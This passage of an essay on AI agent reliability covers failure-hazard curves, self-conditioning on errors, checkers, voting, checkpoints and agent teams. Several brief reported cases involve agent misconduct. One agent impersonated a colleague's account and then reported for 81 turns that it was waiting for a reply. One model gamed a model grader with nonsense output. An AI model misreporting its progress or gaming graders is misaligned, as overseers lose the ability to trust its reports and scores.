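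With a *k* of 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed task time doubles. The table shows results for three agents (or people) with the same 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| | *k* = 1 (constant hazard) | *k* = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | *k* = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 320-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Longest task at 80% success | 13 hours | 6 hours | just under 2 hours |
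| Longest task at 90% success | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

A falling hazard shrinks the 99% horizon from *h*/69 to about *h*/1160 because all three columns have to reach 50% at the same point. If the hazard is low late in the task, it must be high early on for the total risk by the 40-hour mark to be the same. A short task ends before the agent reaches the safer later stretch. An agent that often misreads its instructions but rarely goes wrong afterwards would behave like this. It would be a poor choice for quick errands even though it would do surprisingly well on month-long projects.

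On these numbers, going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length takes about ten doublings instead of six, or nearly six years at the seven-month pace. This assumes that *k* stays the same. Ord noted that *k* had barely changed as models improved, and that nearly all the progress had come from lowering the hazard at every point in the task.

The bottom row deserves little weight, though. A person with a 40-hour horizon can surely do more than a second and a half of work at 99%, so at least the human curve must be wrong that far out. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull does, and Ord reports that METR's curve gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. The data don't show which curve is right, because the two differ mainly on very easy and very hard tasks. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and they matter most to anyone considering letting an agent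 work unsupervised.

### Adding numbers until something goes wrong

If the hazard falls during a task, a model should make fewer mistakes per step as it goes along. Sinha and colleagues checked individual steps in an experiment that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

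All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and even the best had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately from any earlier mistakes in the total, and accuracy still fell as the task went on, so the hazard rose in this task.

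Accuracy could have fallen because the text had grown longer or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models remained almost perfect. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models still had this problem. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, so a model that sees many wrong sums tends to produce another.

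Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. In versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling models to recheck their work was much less effective. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do no more than six. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. GPT-5's result works out at about one uncorrected slip in 10,000 additions.

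This is evidence against the strong version of the sequencing claim. Two things that looked like basic defects of language models, drifting off course and copying their own mistakes, largely disappeared with a training method that companies were already using. But the task was artificial, and the researchers say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. They also examined failed agent runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as having no other approach to try.

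Real tasks also differ in that a mistake exists outside the record. If the tax agent enters the van twice, deleting every mention of this from its notes still leaves two vans on the form. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier tests of self-conditioning used invented histories with no environment behind them. Its experiments separated the record from the environment and found that cleaning the record did harm if the error's consequences remained. The mention of a past mistake can make a model more likely to repeat it, but it may also be the only sign that something needs fixing.

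Error rates can also change differently across parts of a task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small Qwen3 model, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether it had seen the code before. It made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rates for copying and adding stayed roughly level. Errors in recognising repeats rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the model had to look further back and partly because it began to mistake new codes for old ones.

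The perfect counter was also fragile. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's history, and the model carried the wrong number forward in all 20 runs. A reminder of the right number before every message corrected the count within two steps. A single hazard rate for the whole task would not show that one part had a flat error rate, another had a rising one, and a third had no errors until it was disturbed, after which they were close to permanent.

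Failed runs by more realistic agents suggest that much of the risk comes early in a task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failures to their origins by having a Claude model read and label each run. The median failure began 18% of the way through. They also describe a run outside this sample in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent changed its own account name to Alex Turner, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

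If the hazard were constant, a system that fails half of its runs would have a median fault about 42% of the way through the failed runs, so a median of 18% looks like a falling hazard. The comparison is rough, because an agent may continue for a long time after going wrong, which makes its mistake look proportionally earlier. The same study found that 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in most of those no agent acted on it. No response in any of the runs removed the error, partly because runs in which an agent fixed its mistake would mostly have succeeded and so been left out of the sample.

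### One curve, many tasks

The adding experiment found a rising hazard, while METR's data seem to show a falling one. These results can be reconciled because METR's success rates at two hours and eight hours come from different tasks, not from following one task from beginning to end, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose that an agent meets two kinds of task, equally common at every length. Its hazard is constant on both, with a half-life of one hour on the hard kind and 16 hours on the easy kind. Its overall success rate is then 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at four hours would give only 4% at 16. The combined curve flattens as if the hazard fell during a task, even though it is constant within each one, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

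Ord had warned of this in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves a stronger result: any Weibull curve with a *k* of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. The *k* fitted across tasks only sets a minimum for the *k* within them. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises as agents work. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the fitted *k* was 0.53.

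The difference affects how people should supervise an agent. If hazards really fall during a task, the owner of the landscaping firm should watch the first hour of the tax return closely and can relax later. If the curve reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks, an agent that has got through the first hour is probably doing an easy job, but it has become no more dependable. The mixture would also help explain the agent's failures on short tasks, since they would be concentrated in particular tasks that it nearly always gets wrong. A firm could learn which tasks those are and keep them for people.

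Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Success rates also stay nearly level between 2 and 30 minutes. Someone fitting a survival curve could mistake this for a period in which agents rarely fail, when it may only reflect METR's choice of tasks.

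Even the 80% horizons are in dispute for these reasons. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) accounted for differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length and estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at less than a minute, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. People who work with METR replied that its method already captures most of this variation. One of them, a statistician, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He or she suspected that Moss had included too much noise from tasks whose human completion times were only estimates. Because careful people disagree this much about the 80% horizons, the 99% figures are little better than guesses.

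Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If succeeding twice is more likely, the hazard must be higher in the second hour than in the first. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's repeated runs. The main analyses showed no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model, and they suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older of two data releases.

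Results from the newer release were less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, a rising hazard could not be established with confidence for any of the release's ten leading models. The method also assumes that repeated runs don't share hidden causes of failure, and that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If long tasks are also harder per minute, the results would look the same as if the agent got worse during the task. So by November, the claim that hazards fall during a task, which Ord accepted in February, had lost most of its support, but no firm conclusion had replaced it.

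Separating the explanations would take experiments that stop the same task at several lengths and repeat each version many times. A firm interested in one job can more simply run the agent on that job many times and count the failures. By the formula *p*ⁿ, an agent with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of succeeding 299 times in a row, so the firm needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent's success rate is above 99%.

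## How far checking, retrying and dividing the work can help

An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if somebody can tell which half. Suppose that the owner of the landscaping firm can recognise a correct tax return perfectly, and runs the agent again whenever a return is wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

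1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

When *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.5 and a perfect checker identifies any success, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of success and seven give 99%. Seven attempts might take one afternoon, whereas getting from 50% to 99% by lengthening the agent's time horizon takes six to ten doublings, or several years at the 2025 pace. Accumulating errors lower the success rate only when nobody catches them.

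Real checkers let some errors through. Suppose that one accepts every correct return but also passes a wrong one with probability *f*. Each attempt then ends in an accepted correct return (probability *p*), an accepted wrong one (probability (1 − *p*)*f*), or a rejection and another try. An accepted return is therefore right with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *p* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.2, that comes to 83%, however many attempts the owner allows. Extra attempts make it more likely that some return gets through, but they don't make that return more likely to be right.

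By the same formula, accepted results are right less often on difficult jobs, because the agent produces more wrong results for the checker to let through. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, just 36% of the results the same checker accepts are right. For 99% of accepted results to be right, a checker can pass about one in 100 wrong results when the agent succeeds half the time, but only about one in 900 when it succeeds one time in ten.

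### Programs and models as checkers

The most dependable checkers are programs. Programmers write tests that run software on inputs with known correct outputs, and mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even these checkers can fail. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof, although only with an extra assumption that a careful user would notice.

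A tax return allows some automatic checks too. A program can confirm that the totals add up and that the agent has read twelve monthly statements, which would catch the missing download for March. But it can't tell that a payment to a garden centre was for a birthday present.

The usual remedy for errors like that is to have a second model review the first one's work. Most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced contained evidence of the error, so a reviewer often has something to find. But it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the worker or another reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, independently, together they miss only 4%, and an accepted return is right 96% of the time. If both wrongly assume that the firm can claim last year's mileage rate on its new van, the second will pass the same wrong returns as the first, and an accepted return is still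 right only 83% of the time. Copies of one model probably share many such mistakes, since they had the same training.

### Saving work along the way

Checking a long job only at the end wastes a lot of good work. Suppose a job would take a person four weeks, and an agent has a 50% time horizon of one week. If the agent's hazard rate is constant, it finishes the job one time in 16. With a perfect check at the end and a restart after every failure, it needs 16 attempts on average, or 64 weeks' worth of work. If it instead checks and saves its work after each week's worth, it can return to the last saved copy, or checkpoint, when a check fails. Each week's worth then takes two attempts on average, so the whole job takes eight weeks' worth of work.

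Checking more often also makes an imperfect checker more useful. If the checker passes 20% of wrong work, work accepted after a single check at the end is right 25% of the time, compared with 48% after four weekly checks. Adding a check of the finished job raises this to 82%, if that check doesn't miss the same errors as the weekly ones. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a similar scaffold, which checks both the subtasks and the completed task and keeps the original instruction visible to every agent.

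A checkpoint preserves files, but the agent may also need to know why it made them that way. Written notes can keep those reasons available when they no longer fit in the context window. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, with and without an added memory, over 23,392 runs. On long tasks, the memory either made no difference or did harm for all ten models. The researchers take this as evidence against simple records of past events, which leaves open whether better-organised notes would help.

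### A million moves without a mistake

When a job divides into very small steps, voting can take the place of a checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves. Leading models of the time usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed beyond that. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

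For each move, the system made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system kept collecting answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning had usually gone wrong in them.

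Suppose that one answer is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The answer that first gets *k* votes ahead is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If the model makes one error in a thousand moves, its chance of finishing the puzzle without voting is effectively zero. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks need little extra voting per move. But the model has to vote at nearly every move. If each answer covers many moves, two answers agree only when every move matches, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of moves per answer.

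The model was as error-prone as before, so the whole improvement came from the scaffold. This is evidence against the strong version of the sequencing claim, in which better scaffolds are among the methods that won't be enough.

The puzzle was an unusually favourable case, however. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan. The positions of the disks were all the information a new model call needed, and the system could compare two answers exactly. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also let models divide up the work themselves, with promising results, but the task was multiplying large numbers, and nobody has divided a tax return into such clearly defined steps.

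Voting also lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 40% of answers are right and the other 60% are the same mistake, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of a correct result from 40% to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of counters by sliding and jumping them. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time, and voting then selected the wrong move. Because of these moves, solving the puzzle one isolated move at a time failed beyond 11 counters a side, a size that takes 143 moves.

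Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to make the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, so that a bad move could cause a visible contradiction. With this change, o4-mini reached 13 counters a side, which takes 195 moves. They also found that different models fail on largely different moves, so mixing models should help with voting and probably with reviewing.

### Teams of agents

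The most impressive agent teams of 2026 worked on mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote its 13 million lines in Lean over 11 days, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic's technical report they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

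The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. In the successful run, they shared a graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so any agent could see which pieces were ready to work on. This organised record seems to be why the run succeeded.

Two months later a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and a proof one-seventh as long, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). One agent led and 999 helped, claiming tasks and leaving notes in an ordinary database. No researcher directed them. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the team started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 proved lemmas (smaller results) from the September run.

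Teams of AI agents have built large pieces of software, but the results are less finished. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. But new features repeatedly broke old ones, and some parts stayed incomplete, according to Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the coding company Cursor ran a team of agents for a week to build a web browser, which Cursor's chief executive said "kind of works". Willison had not expected a project like this until 2029. He thought existing browser test suites would make it much easier, because they specify what a browser should do.

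All of these jobs suited agents unusually well because they had exact goals, automatic checks and disposable drafts.

Agents have more trouble when they must rely on each other. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 32 puzzles that a single model could solve easily, split the information between two copies of the model, and compared the pair's score with that of one copy that had all the information. On average, pairs did worse for all 11 models. The weakest models lost about half their success, and stronger ones lost less. In the failed conversations, agents invented facts, didn't ask for what they were missing, or accepted their partner's answer without working it out again. Any of these habits would also make an agent worse at checking another's work. Instructions aimed at these habits recovered a substantial part of the loss, so at least some of the problem is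 easy to fix.

Cooperation is harder still when agents must act at the same time. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), language models scored about 6% overall. They did better when one agent could start something and another could finish it later. When agents had to agree on a target and act at the same moment, the best model scored 18% on the hardest tasks. Similarly, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived colleagues.

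Whether a team of agents helps depends largely on the structure of the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 set-ups with matched budgets. Extra agents helped on tasks that divide into separate parts, but could badly hurt performance on tasks with many steps that must be done in order. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that the gains from larger teams follow the same laws as the gains from connecting more computers. The best-known of those laws is the one Gwern applied to slow humans. If a fifth of a job has to be done in sequence, no number of helpers can make the whole job more than five times faster.

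### When handing over makes things worse

Some people argue that dividing a long job among fresh agents lowers the chance of success. If the hazard falls during a task, as in the Weibull model, each new agent starts again at the riskiest point.

The table applies this to the four-week job and the agent with a one-week horizon. For the falling hazard, *k* is 0.6, the typical estimate for AI agents. The imperfect checks pass 20% of wrong work.

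| | One agent, whole job | Four fresh agents, one week each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, no checks | 6% | 6% |
| Falling hazard, no checks | 20% | 6% |
| Constant hazard, imperfect checks | 25% | 48% |
| Falling hazard, imperfect checks | 56% | 48% |

The argument is correct but incomplete. With a falling hazard and no checks, handing the work to fresh agents cuts the chance of success by more than two thirds. Even with checks, it can do slightly worse than using a single agent if the checks are imperfect. But the table assumes that checking four weeks of work is as easy as checking one, which favors the single agent. Dividing the job also saves work. With perfect checks and a falling hazard, four fresh agents need eight weeks' worth of work on average, while a single agent that starts over after each failure needs about 20.

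The argument also depends on the hazard falling during a task, which Zhao's analysis put in doubt. If the curve instead comes from a mix of easy and hard jobs, each with a constant hazard, four fresh agents do exactly as well as one. If the hazard rises during a job, because the agent copies its own mistakes or loses track of a growing record, fresh agents do better.

Even if hazards do fall during a project, handing the work to a new agent need not lose all of that gain. A person becomes less likely to fail partly by learning how the project works, and an agent without continual learning can still write some of that down for its successor. How much carries over depends on the quality of the notes, and nobody seems to have measured it on month-long jobs.

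### Mistakes that no retry can fix

Restoring a checkpoint lets an agent retry a task, but it doesn't undo the failed attempt's outside effects, such as an email sent to a supplier. A scaffold can hold back risky actions until a reviewer approves them, which works well for filing a tax return. It works less well when the only way to learn whether an action was right is to take it. For example, an agent that offers a supplier too much for a van can't restart the negotiation.

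Checks also depend on having the right goal. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it would also confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that its agents had proved Fermat's theorem as the standard Lean library states it. There is no such reference for the correct reading of "do the van like last year". If the agent misreads that message and passes its reading on, an otherwise flawless return can pass the tests, the review and a unanimous vote without being what the owner wanted.

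Finally, checking costs money. The September proof used about six billion output tokens. Coordination can be expensive even on ordinary tasks. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that several multi-agent systems typically used between 105,000 and 170,000 tokens per task, while a scaffold designed for long jobs used 2.6 million on the same tasks. Falling prices will help, but not much where only a person can judge the result, as when the owner of a tax return has to read seven attempts at it.

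## Why training produced good answers before dependable action

Checking matters during training as well as in use. A model can learn from existing text that a £600 phone is partly deductible without anyone checking its work, because each exercise is to predict the next word and the text already contains the answer. To learn to prepare a whole tax return, it has to practise, and something has to score its attempts. Much of the case for expecting expert-level answers before dependable autonomous work rests on how much less it costs to train a model on text than through practice.

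### What text leaves out

During pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more likely, and repeats this trillions of times. Knowing the tax rules makes it easier to predict the next word of a tax guide, so the model gradually learns them. In his October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that pretraining also builds more general skills, such as spotting a new pattern and continuing it. He suspected that knowledge from pretraining sometimes hinders agents, because they rely on it too much in situations unlike anything on the internet.

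Most text records what people concluded and very little of how they got there. A tax guide gives the rule for vans, but accountants rarely publish the steps of a particular job, such as opening the wrong bank statement, finding a £480 discrepancy, tracing it to a garden centre and ringing the client. Keystrokes and mouse clicks are recorded even less often. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) points out that AI companies have no collection of recorded computer work comparable to the internet's stock of text. He quotes the start-up Mechanize, which compares the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980.

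A model can therefore be able to explain how to do a task and still fail to do it. Erdil and Barnett, the two Epoch researchers with very different timelines, discussed an example in 2025. Claude's training data included so many guides to the video game Pokémon Red that it could probably have told a stuck player where to go. But when Claude played the game, it took about 72 hours to get out of Mt Moon, an early cave. Barnett had similar trouble with Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites for him. It kept repeating steps without making progress on pages where a chatbot could probably have told him which button to press.

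Missing records can't be the whole explanation, though. Mathematicians also publish finished proofs and leave out the dead ends, yet models have become very good at research mathematics. Programming is unusual because public code histories, bug reports and forum threads preserve many mistakes along with their fixes, which may have given coding agents a head start. Even in programming, Karpathy found in 2025 that agents were good at code that is common on the internet and much worse at his own unusual project, as Willison noted at the time.

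### One score after hours of work

Reinforcement learning can supply the missing practice, since the model produces its own dead ends and corrections. In Karpathy's example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem, and three reach the correct answer. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved the problem would instead think about which parts had gone well.

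Working out which steps deserve the credit gets harder as tasks get longer. Suppose that the tax agent sometimes checks whether a bank statement has finished downloading, and that this habit raises its chance of a correct return from 50% to 51%. If the only feedback is whether the return was correct, it takes about 40,000 attempts, half of them with the habit, to tell the improvement apart from luck. (The same attempts can teach many other habits at once, so the cost per lesson is lower than this suggests.)

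In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated how much a model can learn from each token it processes. He measured this in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A model can learn up to 16 bits from each token of text at the start of pretraining, and about 3 bits once it can partly predict what comes next. When training marks an attempt only as a success or a failure, the model can learn at most one bit from the whole attempt, however long it is. Reasoning problems required more than 10,000 tokens each at the time, and Ord guessed that a task that takes a person about an hour and a half might require a million.

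A million tokens of tax guides offer about three million bits, while a single million-token attempt at a tax return offers at most one bit. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* offers −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which equals one only when success and failure are equally likely.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Most that one attempt can teach | Tokens needed per bit, at a million per attempt |
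|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits | 2 million |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits | 12 million |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 88 million |

Patel similarly argues that reinforcement learning gets less information from the same amount of computing, because long attempts produce fewer scores and, for most of training, each score carries very little information.

An agent that nearly always fails learns slowly by reinforcement, because it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Karpathy ran into this at OpenAI, where he worked on an early agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse and hardly ever reached a reward by chance. Today's agents start out as language models, which succeed often enough for practice to help. Reinforcement learning needed a reasonably competent model to start from, and pretraining on text supplied one. This is probably the best argument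 that knowledge came before dependable action for a reason, but it doesn't explain how long dependable action should take to follow.

An expert agent also learns slowly, because it nearly always succeeds. Ord notes that this could make it expensive to train agents to the 99% reliability that many uses require. This slow learning may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy.

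A company can get more information from each attempt by scoring parts of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a tax return breaks down into small, common tasks that are easy to check. A company could train an agent on those tasks with clear feedback. This should work well for reading receipts and filling in forms. It would help less with working out what the owner meant by "like last year", because there is no obvious way for a program to score that.

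Another model could score the answers, but Karpathy warned that the model being trained learns to produce wrong answers that score well. In one case he recalled, scores on maths problems suddenly became perfect. The answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the scoring model rated as certainly correct. A company can train the scoring model to reject that string, but other nonsense strings will still score well.

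Ord is careful with his figures, which are upper limits on what a model could learn. The bits also differ in value. An accountant gains more from learning whether a tax return was right than from learning the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board. Inefficiency alone doesn't slow progress. If practice needs 10,000 times as much computing as reading to teach the same lesson, improvement starts later, but each doubling of computing can still help as much as before. Progress slows only if the computing needed per lesson keeps rising, which Ord expects to happen as companies train agents on longer tasks.

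So far, the method has done better than these numbers might suggest. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates that time horizons had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. It attributes the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning from a small base, and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a large share of computing budgets. Ord is more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimating that companies need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing on each problem. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate is based on limited data and that the cost of any given level of ability falls quickly.

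Ord explains the success by arguing that reinforcement learning teaches a few things deeply. DeepMind once had a system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models thousands of skills that nobody had planned to teach. If Ord is right, dependable agents will arrive in one field after another as companies build training tasks for each, and good results in programming will be fairly weak evidence that agents can do bookkeeping.

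### Skills that evolution refined

Erdil's argument for a long lag starts from Moravec's paradox. Arithmetic and chess are easy for machines, but walking and picking up a cup, which any healthy child can do, are very hard. The usual explanation is that evolution refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years but did not select for skill at chess. Erdil thinks that carrying out a plan and adapting it to changing circumstances are hard for machines for the same reason.

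His clue is how much people differ in a skill. Erdil and Barnett discuss how computers needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power and software progress, taken together, to get from the level of an average club chess player to that of a world champion. People don't differ by anything like that factor in traits that evolution has optimised, such as how much food they need. Almost everyone can cope when a shop turns out to be closed, so coping is probably a highly refined skill that looks unimpressive only because it is so common.

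Erdil also mentions a puzzle that models of the time failed. A model had to find a password hidden in one of a series of numbered files, and each command cost it a dollar. Under the rules, if a file was empty, every lower-numbered file was empty too, so only the last file could contain the password. Yet models that were good at advanced mathematics paid to open files at random.

If evolution has made people efficient at such work, machines should have less of an advantage when they learn it. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent did in 2025. He therefore expects agents to be slow and expensive at first.

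Language fits the argument poorly. Nearly everyone speaks fluently, so by Erdil's test it should have been among the last skills that machines learned. Instead it was one of the first general skills they acquired, because people had written so much down. Plentiful data can evidently make up for the head start that evolution gave humans. It is also unclear whether the argument implies that machines should learn to file tax returns early or late, since evolution did not prepare anyone for that task.

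We also can't use the paradox to predict when AI will do dependable autonomous work. Erdil said he made a very uncertain estimate because he saw no trend in agency to extrapolate, and that a clear, rapid trend on a benchmark he trusted would change his mind. The tenfold yearly growth in time horizons is such a trend for software tasks, so part of his case is out of date as of 2026. He had hoped for broader evidence, such as models working out unfamiliar games without having read a guide.

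### Learning on the job

Patel's argument is about what happens after training. His editors became very good by noticing small things over many months, whereas a model starts each session with the abilities it had at release. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Students can't learn the saxophone this way, however much the teacher improves the notes.

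Models do learn within a session. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions improve after he has rewritten about four of its bad paragraphs, but the improvement is gone by the next session. A summary of the session preserves only some of what the model learned. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes undid an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it. An agent that does the landscaping firm's tax return every year would have the same difficulty retaining what it had learned about the owner's habits.

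Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found support in AI companies' purchases of training environments, which a new industry had grown up to build. These are simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet, and gets a score. He argued that this practice would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, since people can do so without rehearsing every program they might use. He described a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or just looked like them. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argued that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training programme for each laboratory.

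Mowshowitz thinks much of this is a matter of effort. The notes for the next saxophonist can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and come with purpose-built tools, and the teacher can send in the identical student as often as needed. Patel could give the model a collection of his past edits at the start of each session. Claude Code could write the reason for an improvement next to the code, where the agent would see it before removing anything. Mowshowitz adds that employers spend years training some employees, and that hardly anyone has put comparable effort into training an AI worker.

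Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thinks people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is not so different from reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he sees both as differences of degree, and both are improving. Greenblatt also doubted that a lack of on-the-job learning held agents back on most tasks. Several failures in real businesses support this. Mona, for example, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, a mistake that could have been avoided without six months' experience.

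The training environments may show that models can't learn for themselves, as Patel says, but they are also a way to shorten the lag between good answers and dependable work without solving that problem. A spreadsheet environment pays for itself because millions of people use spreadsheets, while one built for a single laboratory's slides would never recover its cost. Agents trained this way should become dependable first at work that is much the same everywhere, and last at work that depends on how one firm does things. Patel replies that every job involves a hundred small judgments a day that differ between people, and even from one day to the next. If so, agents could take over many tasks but very few whole jobs.

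A long project doesn't in itself require a model that learns, contrary to the broadest form of Patel's argument. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 2026 worked for 11 days without continual learning, because a shared graph of statements served as their memory. But that graph recorded exact statements, and nobody has a similar notation for an owner's preferences. Ordinary notes still seem a poor substitute for experience, since the manager agent forgot its own lateness policy and ten models did no better on long tasks when given an added memory.

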